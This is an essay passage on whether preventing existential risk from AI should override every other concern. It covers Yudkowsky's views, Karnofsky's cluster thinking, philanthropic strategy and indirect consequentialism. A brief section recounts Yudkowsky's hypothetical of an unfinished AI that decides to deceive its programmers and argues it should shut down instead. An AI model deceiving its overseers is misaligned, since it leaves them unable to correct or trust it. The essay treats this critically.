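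Yudkowsky recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he early on assumed a superintelligence would have good values by default. He also had an elaborate argument for building one in any case, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero, so we can ignore that possibility when making choices. We should therefore act as though life has a meaning, even if we don't know what it is. Humans have failed to discover it, so we need a superintelligence to do so. If the superintelligence wiped us out, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be right or wrong.

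Looking back, Yudkowsky points out that the same trick works if every outcome has a value of 100. Life would then be full of meaning, but our choices would still make no difference. He had also assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to compel any mind must be what humans mean by "right". With so many lives to save and nanotechnology weapons perhaps on the way, he thought he had to go ahead at full speed with the best concepts he had, rather than stop to check them.

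By late 2002 Yudkowsky had realised how dangerous his plans to build AI had been. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes another would-be AI builder who, once persuaded of the danger, lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought it would be too prideful to say this of himself, because it would confirm his own importance just when his ego deserved a blow. But he also refused to take comfort in never having had any code ready to run. He decided to stop until he knew positively that it was safe to go on.

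His priorities stayed the same through this change. In the same essay he describes the future as something he had learned as a child to treasure, "far more important than my own life". But wanting a wonderful future and preventing extinction began to require the same work only after he gave up the belief that nothing could destroy that future.

People who agreed about the danger could still disagree about what to do. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied that solving the safety problem would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on finishing the safety work beforehand was unlikely to build one first.

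### Something to protect

In his January 2008 essay *Something to Protect*, Yudkowsky came closest to recommending a motive like his own. He argues that people become rational only when something matters more to them than being rational.

Someone whose only aim is to be rational has to rely on her existing idea of rationality, and if that idea is wrong, following it more closely won't correct it. Yudkowsky imagines a person who thinks it is rational to believe a Great Teacher. The Teacher says the sky is green. She looks up and sees blue, but decides that a rational person would still believe the Teacher. To discover her mistake, she needs a goal besides being rational, so that she can notice when her method fails to achieve it.

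Yudkowsky returns to the choice in "Circular Altruism" between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving 500, but supposes that a parent's daughter is among the 500. Her chance of survival is 80 per cent if the parent chooses certainty and 90 per cent if the parent gambles. A parent who thought certainty was the rational choice, but who cares more about her daughter than about being rational, will gamble, and may learn that her idea of rationality was wrong. Yudkowsky thinks an altruist should gamble too, because everyone among the 500 is somebody's child.

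Yudkowsky doesn't think fear for one's own life is enough to make a person break with the crowd, because most people are more afraid of looking odd. He points to teenagers who drink at parties and then drive home, apparently because they would rather risk death than disapproval. He concludes that it takes something more important than one's life or pride. In his own case, he says, growing up with a strong belief that he ought to be rational had made him better at it than most people, but he improved further only once he had "something terribly important" that he needed to do.

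He qualifies this by saying that nobody should deliberately believe a falsehood because it is useful, and that people who go looking for a good cause will only settle on a cliché. A reader who desperately wanted to believe true things but had no cause to serve asked whether that meant being doomed. Yudkowsky said he could not answer from experience, because his own cause "just fell into my lap".

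The evidence for his claim is thin, consisting of his own history, a thought experiment and the observation that science defeated superstition by producing better technology. Desperate parents may do the arithmetic, but they also buy quack cures. Even if he is right, the argument doesn't favour existential risk over any other cause, since saving one endangered daughter would work just as well as a motive.

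Yudkowsky deliberately left his own cause out of *Something to Protect*. He explained in the comments that naming it would have turned an essay on rationality into "overt propaganda". He named it in another essay on 7 February 2009. According to the summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect*, his motive is a future much better than the present, rather than Friendly AI or specifically the preservation of human values. Yudkowsky wrote in that essay that imagining children who would grow up never knowing a world like ours moved him to tears. But he also said that not everything that moves him has to be a cause. When he listens to Bach, he does not think about how every copy of the music might be vaporised if things go wrong.

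### Heroic responsibility

In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the novel he began publishing online in 2010, Yudkowsky has his hero, Harry, argue for a more demanding idea, which Harry calls heroic responsibility. Harry tells Hermione, who has been trying to protect other pupils from bullies, that her duty doesn't end when she reports the problem to a teacher. If the teacher fails to stop the bullying, he says, it is still her fault, and she can't excuse herself by saying that she followed the rules, that someone else was in charge or that she did her best.

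The idea is about who has to act and what counts as an excuse. It applies to school bullies as readily as to extinction, so a person could accept it without ranking extinction above other concerns. A character's speech doesn't establish what his author believes, but Yudkowsky had written something very similar in his own voice. "Nature does not accept even the most righteous excuses," he says in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, adding that nobody has matched the difficulty of the apocalypse to our skills or promised us a fair chance. Someone who believes this and also expects AI to kill everyone can't leave the problem to an institute or a government.

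### Mosquito nets, nuclear war and working without hope

In 2016 the science journalist John Horgan, interviewing Yudkowsky for Scientific American, suggested that the Singularity was a fantasy that distracted people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky replied by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, superhuman AI never arrives or is easy to control, and MIRI has wasted money that could have bought mosquito nets. In the second, donors buy the nets, and the children they save grow up and are then killed by AI. He thought we were more likely to live in the second world.

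This reasoning depends on a forecast. Yudkowsky accepts that the nets save lives and that he would regret the waste if he were wrong, so he is not treating extinction as outweighing every other concern however improbable it is.

Horgan also asked Yudkowsky what would top his to-do list if he were king of the world. Yudkowsky first wished that an unemployed person could drive someone to work for five dollars without losing benefits or filling in forms, then went on to taxes, copyright and housing. He evidently cared about the unemployed, but he also connected these reforms to preventing extinction. He said they might not matter directly in two hundred million years, but the goodwill from an economic boom might help his government when it had to decide what to do about AI.

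On Twitter in 2023, someone asked Yudkowsky how many people were allowed to die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a human's). He answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable breeding population, with room to spare, and that they should have a sustainable food supply. As long as that was true, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the post because he worried that some people would think he was advocating a nuclear first strike. A critic who quoted it in an online discussion had seen no evidence that he advocated one, but thought it fair to infer that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI.

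Anyone who is certain that AGI would kill everyone should prefer a disaster with survivors, even if she cares only about people alive today. But if she puts the chance at 50 per cent, preventing AGI would save an expected four billion of the eight billion people now alive, and a war that killed seven billion would be worse. Yudkowsky's answer seems to allow for such a war, so it makes sense only if he was nearly certain of extinction or gave great weight to future generations. His remark about the stars suggests that future generations were at least part of the reason.

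Yudkowsky deleted the post to avoid a misunderstanding, which is different from taking back the comparison. But someone can think one outcome is better than another without approving of every way to bring it about, and he has long held that some harmful means should not be used even for good ends.

Also in 2023, Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. In a follow-up session, the host, Ryan Sean Adams, asked him about the line "We've given up hope, but not the fight," which Adams attributed to an executive director at MIRI. Yudkowsky asked what else there was to do. If you have no good ideas, he said, you take your mediocre ones and "pursue those until the world ends". This is strong evidence about his motive, since he kept working when he no longer expected to succeed. It is weaker evidence that he ranked this work strictly above everything else. People can keep working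 because they see no better use for their time, without believing that the work would justify neglecting their families or breaking their word.

### Whether anyone could replace him

Others have reported, or complained, that people considered Yudkowsky indispensable. In the October 2025 conversation that Davis published, Taylor recalled that "either Anna or Nate" (presumably Anna Salamon or Nate Soares) had told her that humanity would not have a chance without Yudkowsky personally.

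Taylor was remembering a remark from years earlier, and she was unsure who had made it. Her recollection is modest evidence that one senior colleague thought Yudkowsky was irreplaceable, but it doesn't show that he thought so himself.

Yudkowsky had said something somewhat similar in 2010, however, when a LessWrong reader asked what would happen to the research if a meteorite killed him. He answered on video that Vassar would take over responsibility for getting the planet through safely, but that he knew of nobody who could take over his own part. If he did, he said, they would already be working together.

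That August a LessWrong member with the username multifoliaterose criticised Yudkowsky's statements about his own importance in two posts, "Existential Risk and Public Relations" and "The Importance of Self-Doubt". The critic accepted the case for reducing existential risk but thought such remarks put other people off it. One reader would have preferred the personal parts in an email. The critic replied that Yudkowsky did not appear to be reading private messages.

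The critic understood Vassar to believe that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting. One commenter found this reasonable. Another pointed out that many people with money are irrational, and that an extra hundred million dollars would reduce the risk even if much of it went to less likely dangers. Someone else thought that Yudkowsky's high opinion of his intelligence and importance was probably justified, and that he had only broken a taboo by expressing it.

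The critic also put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical part in a successful Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky replied that he wished the rules of argument allowed him to declare victory at that point. He had good reason to object, since one in a billion is about the chance one might give a random person, and Yudkowsky was one of very few people working on the problem full time. But even if the critic's estimate was far too low, Yudkowsky's own could still be wrong.

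This dispute was largely about Yudkowsky himself, not about the importance of preventing extinction. A researcher can think that preventing extinction matters most and also that a hundred colleagues would do her job better. Yudkowsky had already written about how hard it is to discuss his own abilities. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he says that he no longer tries so hard to play down his intelligence, because that only calls attention to it.

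### Vassar's defence

Vassar's denial that anyone lives a whole life for the cause deserves some weight, because he knows Yudkowsky well and has little reason to flatter him. They have known each other for more than 20 years but have drifted far apart. In an August 2026 interview with Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, Vassar called the people trying to pause AI "bad people" and spent part of the conversation criticising Yudkowsky.

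His example is weaker than it looks, though, because the Harry Potter novel may have been part of the mission. It teaches many of the same ideas as the Sequences, and in 2009 Yudkowsky had advised that people who write about rationality to recruit for a cause must also pursue rationality for its own sake, or the writing will fail. But the mission was probably not his only reason for writing the novel, since he told Horgan that he had first tried not writing fiction and it hadn't worked.

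Earlier in the 2025 conversation, Metz had asked Vassar what he had aimed to do when he joined the community. Vassar pointed to a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about extinction from AI, and said that "everybody's goal all the time has been this". He meant persuading people to pay attention to fairly simple arguments. The two remarks are consistent, and together they suggest a group of people who shared one dominant, long-lasting purpose but also had other interests.

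### How the four meanings fit him

Yudkowsky's writings do not show that he ranks existential risk strictly above everything else. The deleted post is the best evidence that he does, but it could be explained equally well by his giving existential risk a very large but finite weight, or by his being nearly certain of doom. The limits he places on acceptable means are evidence against a strict ranking.

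Yudkowsky has clearly given existential risk very large weight since about 2002, when he realised that humanity could lose its future. If his forecast is right, that weight is large enough for him to prefer research with uncertain benefits to mosquito nets that would save children now.

Judging by his own words from 1996 to 2023, saving the world has also been Yudkowsky's main personal motive. At first, however, he hoped to do it by creating the kind of AI he now fears, and in 2009 he said he was working more for a wonderful future than against extinction.

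His institute worked on AI and left other existential risks, such as pandemics and asteroids, to other groups. Its staff could have done that work without feeling personally responsible for humanity's survival, but some of the people Taylor knew there evidently felt responsible.

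## The case for treating existential risk as one consideration among several

Many people who fear AI do not feel that kind of responsibility, and some think that nobody should have to. The LessWrong post *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a conversation with a safety researcher who had become fairly sure that alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend, would be easy. When he told people this, they asked whether he was more than 99 per cent sure, and whether he should keep working on it because of the other 1 per cent. The post agrees that 1 per cent of something huge is still huge, but argues that someone whose top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important should notice the change, and that his friends should let him step back.

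Supporters of treating existential risk as one consideration among several have two main arguments, and a person can accept either without the other. The first is that estimates of how much we can reduce the risk of extinction are too uncertain to outweigh everything else, however large the numbers. The second is that people would have other goals worth pursuing even if the estimates were perfect.

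### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky made the argument about shaky estimates in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds a single model of a decision, makes her best guess at each step, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson lists ten propositions that must all be true and gives each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. Multiplying these gives cryonics a 0.1 to 11 per cent chance of working. If one of the ten deserves a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson has overlooked an eleventh, the answer is far too high.

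A cluster thinker looks at the same decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, the opinion of experts, and how similar projects have turned out. She weighs each one by how robust it is, meaning how likely its conclusion is to hold up if she learns more. A perspective that isn't robust can have only limited influence on her decision, whatever numbers it contains. For example, a doubtful argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a doubtful argument that it is ten times as promising. She also requires stronger arguments for stranger conclusions.

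The cap limits how much an estimate counts, whereas Karnofsky's earlier adjustment for rough estimates shrank the estimate itself. A cluster thinker can therefore give little weight to her guess about a speculative outcome without believing that the outcome is improbable, or even having a settled view about it.

Karnofsky points out that good forecasting systems usually combine several models. If one model's output differed from the others' by a factor of ten billion, the system's designers would suspect a coding error. He also imagines a drunk person who has thought of a clever reason to jump from a height. She can't correct for being drunk by adjusting her estimates, because she would adjust them with the same impaired judgement. She would be safer with a firm limit on what any strange argument can persuade her to do. Finally, he worries about effects nobody has thought of, which he expects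 to make up most of a donation's impact. He thinks expert opinion and ordinary morality are often better guides to those effects than a list of the foreseeable ones.

He believes the world needs more sequence thinking, because it exposes assumptions and produces ideas that conventional people would never reach. He uses it to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

### One donation, worked both ways

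In Karnofsky's illustration, a donor chooses between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to improve the odds of settling space. The same method works if an AI safety institute replaces the space research. Suppose a donor has $1 million, vaccines save a life for $5,000, and the institute would use her money to cut extinction risk by one in a billion. If she accepts Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth, the institute saves ten million lives in expectation. These starting figures are invented, but the discounts in the table are the ones Karnofsky used.

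| Step in the sequence | Vaccines | AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of lives saved | 200 | 10,000,000 |
| Discount for weak or speculative estimates | 50% | 95% |
| Discount for doubts about the organisation | 50% | 75% |
| Discount because experts prefer vaccines | none | 80% |
| Discount for the record of similar charities | none | 95% |
| Final estimate of lives saved | 50 | 1,250 |

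The institute wins by 25 to 1, even though the discounts have cut its estimate by a factor of 8,000.

Now suppose that she caps the speculative calculation, counting it as only 10 to 1 in the institute's favour instead of 50,000 to 1. The other considerations all favour vaccines, by 2 to 1 for the quality of the organisation, 5 to 1 for expert opinion and 20 to 1 for track record. Multiplied together, they favour vaccines by 200 to 1, so the overall result favours vaccines by 20 to 1. If she then decides that there could be a million times as many future people, the final estimate for the institute in the table rises to more than a billion lives, but the capped result does not change.

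Karnofsky weighs perspectives by judgement instead of multiplying them, so this calculation is only a rough model of what he does. The result depends heavily on where the donor sets the cap. At 1,000 to 1, the institute would win by 5 to 1. Karnofsky admits that he has not defined robustness precisely, so two careful people could choose very different caps. The cap matters here only if the donor counts future people. If the donor counts just the eight billion people now alive, the institute saves eight lives before any discount, and vaccines win on either method.

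Another way to stop enormous numbers from dominating is to put an upper limit on value. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily. Intuitively, nobody should trade the certainty of that future for a 0.1 per cent chance of an even better one and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. If value has an upper limit, no prize is large enough to justify gambling on a sufficiently small chance of winning it. But extinction would still forfeit nearly all the value possible within the limit, so the limit does little to weaken the case for preventing a fairly likely catastrophe.

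### Other goals worth having

If the researcher's estimates are sound, she cannot rely on doubts about evidence to defend staying with her ill father, so she needs a reason to think that the good of the world is not the only thing that should guide her.

In "Moral Saints" (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf imagines a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a person would have no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand. She could hardly justify a passion for fine cooking, and a cynical sense of humour would fit badly with her determination to think the best of people. Wolf is glad that neither she nor the people she loves are like this. She concludes that moral goodness is one standard for judging a life, and that a person who falls short of the moral maximum for the sake of other excellent things needs no excuse.

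Wolf's examples are persuasive about ordinary times, but someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years may reply that playing the oboe can be postponed. Bernard Williams's argument is harder to answer this way because it concerns convictions rather than hobbies. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he describes George, an unemployed chemist with small children who could take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George is deeply opposed to such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and advance the research faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it treats the commitments around which he has built his life as just more feelings to be weighed, and expects him to drop them whenever someone else's plans change the total.

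Some AI safety researchers face almost the same choice. They think companies should stop building more powerful systems, but expect that if they refuse a job at one of those companies, someone less careful will take it. On the priority view, a researcher's objection to the work matters only if it affects the risk. On Williams's view, it also matters that she would be the one doing the building. But he did not think integrity should always come first. In his other famous case, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a traveller named Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim probably should. If nineteen lives can outweigh Jim's refusal to kill, a large enough reduction in the risk of extinction could presumably outweigh George's refusal to make weapons.

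Julia Wise (2019), in *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*, gave a more practical version of the plural view. She was then running Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Wise wants to improve the world, and she also wants to enjoy her children, be a good wife and stay close to her friends. When a friend raises money for a sick uncle, she gives from the budget that also pays for coffee with friends, and doesn't claim that this is the best use of charitable money. She has a separate budget for doing as much good as possible, and uses evidence to decide where that money goes.

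In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at about one in ten. But he also advises readers not to be fanatical, since safeguarding the future, though extremely important, is not humanity's only priority. He warns them against lecturing people about why extinction matters more than the causes they already love, and against abandoning their integrity because the stakes are high. A supporter of the priority view could follow this advice just to avoid giving the cause a bad name, but Ord's remark about humanity's priorities is more than tactical advice.

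### How one funder divides its money

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded, adopted the plural view as policy, which he explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. For example, GiveWell estimated that a malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against battery cages gave hens the equivalent of an extra year of life for every cent spent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and none if hens don't matter at all. More research on malaria or cages would not settle how much hens matter.

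Karnofsky chose to spread money across several worldviews rather than back only one. He considered the argument that if one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest, it is the best bet even with only a 1 per cent chance of being right. He spread the money mainly because he thought the plausible worldviews were much closer in value than that, and because each cause runs out of good opportunities. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much.

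Suppose there are ten causes, and that one grant does five units of good in the best cause and one unit in each of the others. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that ten grants to one cause do only twice as much good as one grant. Giving one grant to each cause then does 14 units of good, while giving all ten to the best cause does 10. Concentration is better once the best cause is more than nine times as good as the others. At fifty times as good, concentrating does 100 units of good and spreading does 59. Karnofsky acknowledges that diminishing returns justify spreading money only among causes of roughly similar value. His policy therefore depends heavily on the cap on these ratios. A funder who believes a claim of 10,000 to 1 should concentrate, but for one who treats it as 10 to 1, the two strategies do almost equally well.

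Another of his arguments does not require comparing the causes. Before they know which of them will be rich, people with different values might all agree that whoever gets the money will put some of it into everyone's causes. The rich person would then achieve perhaps half as much for her own cause, but everyone else would be far better off. Working in several areas also gives a funder experienced staff in each, which is useful if its priorities later change.

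Coefficient Giving (2025), which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds work in more than a dozen areas, from air quality to pandemic preparedness. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls doubting that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He now thinks that people who expected very capable AI soon have predicted its progress better than he did. The organisation has also increased its grants for technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion. Berger adds that it still has to make some zero-sum choices between worldviews.

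In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) described that increase as a one-off surge. Four months later, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) announced further funding, including $2 billion for malaria, which brought the total to $4.5 billion over three years. Otis Reid, who leads the organisation's global health work, expects donors to give far more to such programmes in the coming years, so he wants to pay for good opportunities now and prepare others that later donors can expand.

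Part of this pattern is consistent with the priority view, because AI safety has a limited supply of researchers to fund and staff to assess grants. But a funder who cared only about extinction would probably save its spare billions for later AI work rather than spend them on malaria.

### Why 80,000 Hours chose AI

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has instead narrowed its focus. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to cover many others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that nearly all of its new work would be about AGI. It thought that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that few people were working on the dangers, and that there was still time to influence the laws and norms that would govern it. It also had too few writers and researchers to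 cover AI properly along with everything else.

In its announcement, 80,000 Hours called the decision "taking a bet" and said it expected other causes to become more neglected as a result. It did not claim that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI, and it referred readers to other advisers, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI by 2030, but 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

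The change has not altered the strategy. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes dangers from advanced AI, including AI systems that seek power and people who use AI to seize it, as the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". But in the same document it says that it does not take expected-value calculations literally, tries to consider a range of perspectives, and avoids breaking common-sense moral rules in pursuit of a single idea of the good. It would also change its focus if it stopped believing AI was the most pressing problem.

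So 80,000 Hours has a single main mission without holding the priority view in its strict form. Its disagreement with Coefficient Giving is narrower than their spending suggests, and comes partly from their different resources. A funder with billions of dollars soon exhausts the best grants in one field. A small team of writers runs out of time first, so writing about global health means writing less about AI. Listing a job takes much less time than writing an article, and the 80,000 Hours job board still carries some jobs unrelated to AI for that reason.

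### Could several goals become an excuse for comfort?

A utilitarian who commented on Wise's essay thought she had passed too quickly over whether people should have any ultimate goals besides the good of everyone. The commenter saw no reason to care more about Wise's friends than about strangers, and agreed that people need some activities to stay healthy but didn't think this justified every donation to a local arts group that middle-class people approve of. The commenter also argued that the people who write about the burden of morality tend to be those who find it a burden, so their advice may be wrong for everyone else.

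Wise partly agrees. She later added a note saying that her essay might push people in the wrong direction if they were giving very little to begin with, and that she would now say more clearly that significant resources should go towards improving the world. Her solution is to choose a charitable budget once a year, and she suggests about 10 per cent of income. After that, she can choose between a holiday and a friend's fundraiser as other people do. Another reader doubted that this arrangement could last, because the goal of preventing as much suffering as possible has no natural stopping point, so a person who holds it will keep questioning why their other goals need so much.

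Cluster thinking is open to a similar complaint. Helen Toner, who later served on OpenAI's board, observed that a person who weighs many perspectives can look a lot like someone making excuses, since both respond to a lost argument by producing another. Karnofsky replied that he often mistakes one kind of person for the other. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried about making such excuses himself. If he had ten reasons for a view, he could dismiss the loss of any one, and few critics would have the patience to refute several at once. His remedy was to re-examine all the remaining reasons whenever one failed.

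These remedies require honesty, and the plural view doesn't determine the size of Wise's budget. Someone could set it at 1 per cent and feel content. But the priority view also leaves room for excuses. A person who believes that her work may save the world can justify an expensive flat near the office by the hours it saves her. An annual budget at least gives her a number to compare with other people's.

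### What happens in a real emergency

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised the more serious objection in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. Suppose a donor believes that the solar system is all there is, gives a space charity full marks for potential, and still prefers another charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than she thought. The space charity's score can't go any higher, so her choice doesn't change. Wiblin suspected that capping the weight of each consideration would lead to fewer mistakes, but that they would come in the cases where the most was at stake. Beckstead added that a single uncertain warning of a nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh any number of complaints about rudeness or company policy.

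Karnofsky did not accept that an ideal reasoner would always respond to Wiblin's discovery, but his main answer was that the cap applies to shaky arguments, and that people can make an argument less shaky by investigating it. When an expected-value calculation is robust enough, sequence thinking and cluster thinking lead to the same choice. He himself at first dismissed some other effective altruists' views about global catastrophes as naive chains of logic, then gave them much more weight when he learned how thoroughly their proponents had researched them.

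This is a good answer for a funder with years to study a question, but an emergency may not allow that long. Part of the solution is to require more evidence for actions with more serious downsides. People leave a building when they hear a fire alarm, even though most alarms are false, because leaving takes only a few minutes. But they should make sure there is a fire before knocking down the house next door to stop the flames from spreading. Karnofsky similarly holds that the more harmful the means, the more robust the case for using them has to be.

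Whether the priority view and the plural view lead to the same choice depends on both the probability of catastrophe and how much an action would help. For a rough threshold, suppose a $1 billion programme would reliably remove one thousandth of the risk from AI, and the same money would save 200,000 lives through vaccines. Counting only people now alive, the programme would save as many lives in expectation as the vaccines if the risk were 2.5 per cent. If supporters of the plural view require a ten-to-one advantage before choosing AI work over a proven alternative, they and supporters of the priority view would both fund the programme once the risk reached 25 per cent. But if the one-thousandth figure is a guess, a cluster thinker may refuse to fund the programme even at 90 per cent.

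The threshold is different for someone choosing between preventing a catastrophe and improving the future if humanity survives. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* argues that if the risk is in the tens of per cent, not close to certain, people should also work on how society will govern powerful AI and whether it will mistreat conscious machines. Such work helps only if humanity survives. If removing 1 per cent of the risk is as hard as making the surviving future 1 per cent better, preventing catastrophe is the better choice when the risk is above 50 per cent. If improving the future is ten times easier, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent.

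Individuals may still disagree at levels of risk where funders would not. Suppose the researcher with the ill father would remove a tiny, fixed share of the risk by taking the distant job. If the risk rises from 10 to 90 per cent, her work becomes nine times as valuable. On the plural view, she could reasonably stay with her father at 10 per cent and leave at 90, whereas on the priority view she should leave in either case.

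## Keeping the goal without using it as the daily motive

Under the indirect view, the researcher could also stay with her ill father, because people tend to serve even a supreme goal badly when they consult it at every decision. Similarly, trying hard to fall asleep can keep a person awake.

### What makes an act right and how to choose one

Philosophers distinguish between a standard of rightness, which defines what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, a method of choosing what to do. A tennis player may judge her tactics purely by whether they win matches, but during a rally she plays better if she watches the ball than if she thinks about winning.

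In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick took everyone's happiness as utilitarianism's ultimate standard but denied that it always had to be the motive. If people create more happiness when they act out of affection or loyalty, a utilitarian should want them to act from those motives.

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Peter Railton (1984) describes a husband who uses a general moral goal as his daily motive. John looks after his wife, Anne, with unusual care. When a friend praises him, he explains that people should help others when they are well placed to, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone, and that marriage would be awful if people took no special care of those they love. He mentions his affection for her mainly as something that makes the work easy. Anne might be hurt to hear this, since she might have hoped he did it partly because she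 was Anne.

Railton looks for a solution in a simpler case, a man whose only aim is his own happiness. The man may notice that people who think less about being happy are happier than he is. He would be happier if he loved someone for her own sake, while knowing that this makes him happy and that he would consider leaving if the relationship made him miserable for long. Railton denies that this condition makes the love insincere. A parent can care about both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, although at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict.

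He extends this to people who want the best for everyone. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, explains that Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living in whatever way has the best results, but doesn't especially care about thinking like a consequentialist.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) reply in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* that Railton misidentifies the source of the problem. Whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on when someone would end it, whatever his motives are from day to day. The researcher's father might find this persuasive if he learned that she would leave as soon as her calculations favoured it. But he would probably forgive her for leaving to stop a nuclear war. Most loving relationships have some conditions, so the objection is strongest against someone who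 would leave for a small gain.

Derek Parfit accepted that, on the indirect view, people will sometimes act wrongly from motives they ought to keep. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a much larger one to a stranger. If consequentialism is true, she acts wrongly, but she acts out of a love that it would be wrong for her to lose, because losing it would make things worse overall. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. He also argues that a moral theory could be true even if it implied that everyone ought to believe a different one. If Satan made believing the true theory have terrible effects, people would have good reason to forget it, but it would still be true.

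Sidgwick noticed an uncomfortable consequence of separating the standard for judging actions from the method for choosing them. If most people do best by following ordinary rules, a few unusually good judges might still be right to break them, provided they did so in secret. Anyone who thinks she can save the world will be tempted to think she is one of these judges.

### Why a good reason to do harm is suspicious

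In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people should not cheat to gain power for the good of the group, even when it seems that the group would benefit. He suggests that evolution shaped people to seek power in the sincere belief that they will use it for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. They need not plan this or even notice it. If so, a person's feeling that seizing power would be altruistic is poor evidence that it would be.

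Yudkowsky does not think such rules are right in themselves, and calls his argument "just consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up". Minds with the opposite bias, toward exaggerating the harm they did to others, would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. A well-designed Friendly AI would have neither bias, so he would not be alarmed if it judged that it should push one person in front of a train to save five.

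A commenter compared this with the philosopher R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism, in which ordinary people rely mostly on rules and only an ideal reasoner, the "archangel", could safely calculate every case. Another objected that Yudkowsky had blamed human corruption for everything and overlooked the difficulty of predicting an act's consequences, which even an incorruptible mind would face.

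*Ethical Injunctions*, which Yudkowsky posted on 20 October 2008, covers both problems. It begins with an unfinished AI that concludes it ought to deceive its programmers. The most likely explanation is that the programmers made a mistake in its goals, so Yudkowsky wants it to shut down automatically. It should not consider whether shutting down is a good idea, because an AI with faulty goals would probably decide against it. Similarly, if someone becomes convinced that she should murder an innocent person who has helped her, she has probably made a mistake.

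To see why, suppose that a serious wrong would be for the best on one occasion in 1,000, and that a careful person always recognises that occasion but wrongly sees a justification on 5 per cent of the others. Over 1,000 occasions, she will think the wrong is justified about 51 times and be right once. These figures are invented, but they show how a fairly good judge can be wrong nearly every time she thinks she has found an exception.

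Yudkowsky's other reason concerns acts that occasionally go disastrously wrong in unforeseen ways. A liar, for example, has to guard against every fact that might expose the lie. People had urged him to lie about the Singularity to win more support, and he noticed that they never mentioned this risk.

Whatever corrupted the original calculation may also corrupt a new one that includes these dangers, as with Karnofsky's drunk person, so the new one could still wrongly favour robbing the bank. Yudkowsky adds that when people think they have outgrown their ethics, they always seem to want looser rules. This suggests that they aren't simply correcting mistakes, since that would sometimes lead them to stricter rules.

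Yudkowsky also discusses a case for which he nearly makes an exception to his own rule. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink its cargo of heavy water, which Germany needed for its nuclear research. A watchman found them, believed they were escaping from the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid thanked him but did not warn him, and 18 people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky writes that he "can't say a word against it", although he thinks Germany very probably would not have built a bomb anyway. He ends the essay unsure whether any ethical rule should bind people in every situation.

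One commenter asked which rules an injunction against trusting one's own cleverness should protect, since a society could also teach people that they are not clever enough to question their leader. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the rules he relies on came out of long debate about the lessons of history. It also helps to ask whom a rule protects. A ban on killing or deceiving people limits what the powerful can do to others, while a duty to obey the powerful removes a limit on them.

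### Desperate plans

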